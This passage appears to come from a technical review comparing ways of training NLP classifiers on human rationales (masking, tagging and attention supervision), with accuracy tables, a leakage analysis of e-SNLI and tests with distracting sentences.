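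On five datasets, the best version of Chan and colleagues' method beat the strongest earlier methods by an average of 32.9% on a composite of label performance, agreement with annotators and deletion scores. Some of that lead is unsurprising because the method trains on the deletion scores. The extractor's scores come from its own output layer, so the result also doesn't show how attention supervision compares with a mask. They argue that select-then-predict models lose accuracy because they hide text from the predictor and are hard to train jointly.

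*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the best estimate of how much accuracy is lost by hiding text when the human rationales are the same. It trained BERT on the rationales once with a sentence mask and once with a tagging output on a full-text classifier. The mask model was 90.2% accurate on FEVER and the tagging model 91.9%. On MultiRC the figures were 68.7% and 71.5%. Attention supervision did better than a tagging output in Pruthi and colleagues' test, so it would probably also be more accurate than a mask. But that inference combines results from different datasets, and the film-review training sets were very small.

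### Hiding words or tagging them

Carton and colleagues started from a BERT selector and predictor trained jointly with a mask loss, and looked for changes that would make human rationales improve accuracy. They tried four:

- a heavier penalty for missing a marked word than for keeping an unmarked one
- selection of whole sentences instead of tokens
- tags in place of a mask
- a mask loss only on texts where the human rationale leads the predictor to the correct label

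The tags are two learned vectors, one for important words and one for unimportant words. The model adds the matching tag to each word's own vector, and the predictor then receives every word. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that this no longer guarantees that the predictor uses only the selected words.

They trained 72 combinations of settings on MultiRC and on FEVER, and 36 on e-SNLI. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

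| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full text | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Mask, labels only | 67.2 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Mask, with marks | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Best variant that masks words | 71.0 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Best variant overall, which tags words | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

On MultiRC, training an ordinary mask model on the human rationales raised its token F1 from 22.2% to 46.5% but left it slightly less accurate than plain BERT. The best variant was three points more accurate than BERT. It uses tags, which let the predictor read everything, but the best variant that still masks words is only 0.2 points behind, so the gain came mainly from the other changes. The comparison favours the variants because it sets the best of 72 settings against a single BERT baseline. Sampling error in the test set could explain the improvement on e-SNLI, but the improvements on MultiRC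 and FEVER are too large for that.

The masking variants use fractional masks, so they don't fully hide any word. On e-SNLI, the best masking variant finds 100% of the marked words at a precision of 20.2%. Since annotators marked about a quarter of the tokens, this selector must be passing on nearly the whole text, so its 89.9% accuracy is weak evidence of how much hiding words lowers accuracy.

Carton and colleagues investigated why the ordinary mask model gained nothing on MultiRC. They took a BERT model trained on full texts and gave it only the human rationales as input. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 74%, so the marked sentences help if the selector can find them. They then damaged the rationales at random. Dropping about 40% of the marked tokens eliminated this gain, while adding the same number of irrelevant tokens did much less harm. In one of their examples, the question is how many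 people Susan called, and the answer depends on a sentence saying that she has five friends. The question becomes unanswerable if the selector drops "five", while keeping an extra sentence about her birthday party only adds some irrelevant text.

The ordinary mask model found 52.9% of the marked tokens, less than the roughly 60% that this test suggests is necessary. The best variant found 78.4%, but its precision was still only 44.9%, so its higher accuracy came from selecting more tokens. The 60% figure is only a rough guide, because on FEVER the same test puts the requirement above 90%, yet the ordinary mask model beat BERT while finding 76.7%.

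Some human rationales don't help the classifier. BERT gave the wrong answer for 26% of the MultiRC texts when it saw only the marked sentences, including some texts that it would have labelled correctly if it had seen the full text. Training the selector only on the helpful rationales made no difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on FEVER and e-SNLI. Carton and colleagues suspect that this left the selector with too little training data. One FEVER claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator did not mark the sentence saying that the company belongs to Wanda Group. Carton and colleagues' best model selected that sentence but still judged the claim to be supported.

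### Signs of leakage in e-SNLI

The same tests suggest that e-SNLI's marks reveal the label. A BERT model trained on full texts got 89.7% of whole pairs right, but only 73.9% when it saw just the marked words. After training on marked text as well, it got nearly all pairs right from the marked words alone. Some of that rise comes from getting used to fragments, but fragments can't contain more evidence than the full text. The accuracy above 89.7% must come from the choice of words, which the marking rules tie to the label.

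The damage test supports the same interpretation. For the BERT model trained on marked text, adding unmarked words to e-SNLI rationales did more harm than dropping marked ones, while on MultiRC and FEVER dropping marked words did more harm. If the pattern of marks signals the label, added words would disrupt that pattern even when all the evidence remains.

Carton and colleagues conclude that a model not used to seeing fragments of text underestimates the value of a rationale, while one trained on rationales overestimates it. By that standard, human rationales could help a lot on MultiRC, little on FEVER and by an unclear amount on e-SNLI. Their final results follow that order. Jain and colleagues, however, found that adding human rationales to FRESH did not improve its accuracy on MultiRC.

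### Attention supervision across tasks and models

Kamp and colleagues ran the broadest test of attention supervision discussed here. They used six datasets: film-review sentences, HateXplain, e-SNLI, sentences that do or don't contain an argument, and two grammatical datasets that they adapted. In one of the adapted tasks, the classifier decides whether a sentence names a person, and the name is the rationale. Different versions of the datasets make 14 tasks, and the team trained four models of similar size on each, with three random seeds.

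| Model | Tasks with a higher average F1 | Of those, consistent across runs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 83% |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 43% |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0% |

These percentages mean that ten of the 56 combinations of model and task improved consistently. That count is uncertain because each combination was run only three times.

The gains were sometimes large. The argument dataset has one version where the training and test sentences cover the same topics, such as the minimum wage, and another where the test topics are new. Attention supervision raised BERT's F1 by 1% on familiar topics, from 0.808, and by 14% on new ones, from 0.692 to about 0.79, which closed most of the gap between them. This pattern would appear if supervision made BERT rely less on topic-specific vocabulary, which doesn't help on new topics. But on the new topics, supervision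 lowered the average F1 of Pythia by 7% and of the other two models by 3%, so the benefit doesn't come from the rationales alone.

ModernBERT's best result was a 22% improvement on one version of HateXplain, but the percentage is large partly because the starting F1 was low. F1 rose from 0.499 to about 0.61, still below the 0.660 of unsupervised BERT.

Kamp and colleagues found that sufficiency did not predict where rationales would help. They had expected it to, reasoning that marked words that preserve a prediction on their own should be good training material. Classifiers tended to be right about the texts with the highest sufficiency scores, where removing the context hurt most. For the supervised BERT model on new argument topics, accuracy was 62 percentage points higher in the top tenth of scores than in the bottom tenth. On this evidence, they argue that the score measures the effect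 of the context.

Part of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated. DeYoung and colleagues define it for the predicted label, but Kamp and colleagues compute it for the correct one. A score above 0.5 is then possible only if the classifier gives the correct label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, and so classifies the text correctly. With two labels, a score below −0.5 likewise implies a mistake. Kamp and colleagues report exactly these thresholds for BERT. Their interpretation still holds, because a low score can come from a strong rationale or from context that favors another label.

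### New datasets and added sentences

Attention supervision can help on unfamiliar data even when the training set is large. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs with the e-SNLI annotators' explanations. If an annotator wrote that a dog cannot be sleeping while he swims, the words "dog", "sleeping" and "swims" count as marked. They supervised each of the last layer's 12 heads separately and kept the three that benefited most.

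They tested the classifier on ordinary pairs, on hard pairs that a model reading only the second sentence gets wrong, and on three other datasets. MultiNLI covers more kinds of text, HANS contains pairs that defeat simple rules such as counting shared words, and ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool classifiers. The table shows average accuracy in per cent over 25 random seeds, with one of MultiNLI's two test sets:

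| Test data | No supervision | Attention supervision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| Hard pairs | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
| MultiNLI | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | +1.59 |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.40 |

The gains are small, but with 25 seeds the first three are well established. The gain on HANS is not significant after correction for the number of tests. Stacey and colleagues also shuffled the attention targets within each sentence, so that the classifier was still trained to match targets but the targets no longer marked the words the annotators had chosen. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell to 89.50%, below the unsupervised model, and also fell on the hard pairs and MultiNLI, so the gains depended on the annotators' choice of words. With DeBERTa, a stronger model, supervision added only 0.1 points on ordinary pairs.

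Chen and colleagues tested select-then-predict models in a different way, by adding a distracting sentence to each test text. For the FEVER claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, the added sentence is "Jason Bourne was unmarried." It doesn't affect the correct label, and a selector could simply leave it out. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over adding the sentence at the start and at the end:

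| Model | FEVER, original | FEVER, distracted | MultiRC, original | MultiRC, distracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, labels only | 90.7 | 77.9 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| Full text, marks through a tagging output | 91.9 | 77.1 | 71.5 | 64.0 |
| Mask, labels only | 87.8 | 82.6 | 65.4 | 63.6 |
| Mask, with marks | 90.2 | 81.4 | 68.7 | 63.7 |

The mask models lost less accuracy than the full-text models. On FEVER, they also ended up more accurate. On MultiRC, all four models ended up within a point of each other, so the mask models' smaller drops mostly reflect their lower starting accuracy.

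Training on human rationales made the mask models more accurate on the original texts but more vulnerable to distraction. The drop in accuracy caused by a distracting sentence grew from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER and from 1.8 to 5.0 on MultiRC. On MultiRC, the supervised selector agreed better with the annotators (an F1 of 36.1, compared with 15.8 without rationales), but it also selected the distracting sentence more often (58.7% of the time, compared with 35.8%). A selector trained to recognize evidence will tend to choose a sentence written to resemble it. These selectors must also keep a fixed share of the sentences, 40% on FEVER, which often leaves room for the wrong one.

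Masks don't protect a predictor from distracting text that the selector tends to pick. Chen and colleagues added sentences about a clean or filthy car to hotel reviews, where the task was to judge the hotel's cleanliness. A mask model trained only on labels lost 34.8 points, while the full-text model lost 20.2. When the added sentence called the car "clean" or "dirty", the selector chose that adjective 98.5% of the time. The same kind of mask model lost only 5.8 points on beer reviews, where the full-text model lost 34.3.

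Training the models to ignore irrelevant text helped more. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and trained the models not to select them. On FEVER, this cut the supervised mask model's drop from 8.8 to 3.9 points, but the tagging model's drop fell only from 14.8 to 13.1. A tagging model can learn to label a sentence as irrelevant and still use it. On MultiRC, the tagging model's drop fell from 7.5 to 4.5 points, partly because its accuracy on the original texts fell. The mask model's drop barely changed.

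The two papers can't be ranked against each other because neither tested both methods. Stacey and colleagues tested supervised attention on new datasets, while Chen and colleagues tested masks on familiar datasets with added sentences.

### Why higher accuracy does not show reliance on the marked words

A classifier can become more accurate after training on human rationales and still use a shortcut, because accuracy measures only how many labels are correct, not which words produced them. Suppose a classifier uses "film" as a shortcut and labels 850 of 1,000 reviews correctly. After training on rationales, it also learns that "dull" is negative and labels 880 correctly. The 30 extra reviews may be ones where "film" was no help, and the classifier can still use "film" as before in the other 850.

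In the tagging models, marks can improve accuracy without restricting what the classifier uses. In Pruthi and colleagues' test with 1,200 reviews, adding the tagging output raised accuracy by 1.4 points, although the classifier doesn't need that output to predict a label. The marks presumably helped by improving the word vectors that both outputs share. Attention supervision also changes shared layers, so it could raise accuracy in the same way.

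Shuffled targets, like those in Stacey and colleagues' control, rule out the possibility that any pressure on the attention would have worked, but they don't show how the annotators' information helped. The improvement was twice as large on hard pairs, which a classifier can't solve by reading only the second sentence, as on ordinary pairs, but there were also twice as many errors to correct. Supervision removed a similar proportion of the errors on each test set: 3.9% on ordinary pairs, 3.8% on hard pairs, 3.3% on MultiNLI and 3.7% on HANS. If the classifier had mainly stopped using shortcuts, the proportion should have been higher on the data designed to defeat them.

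Kamp and colleagues tested directly whether supervision had taught BERT and Pythia to base their predictions on the marked words. If it had, the average sufficiency of those words should have moved closer to zero, but it moved further away or became more variable. This fits the attribution tests by Ferreira and colleagues, in which the gains on unfamiliar reviews also came without a measurable shift towards the marked words.

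A mask model's accuracy doesn't show how the selector made its choice either, but researchers can check what reached the predictor. When Chen and colleagues put the distracting sentence at the start of the FEVER texts, the supervised selector passed it on in 88% of cases. The predictor was 92.4% accurate in the 11% of cases where the selector kept the evidence and left out the distracting sentence, and 74.1% accurate where the selector kept the distracting sentence and left out the evidence.
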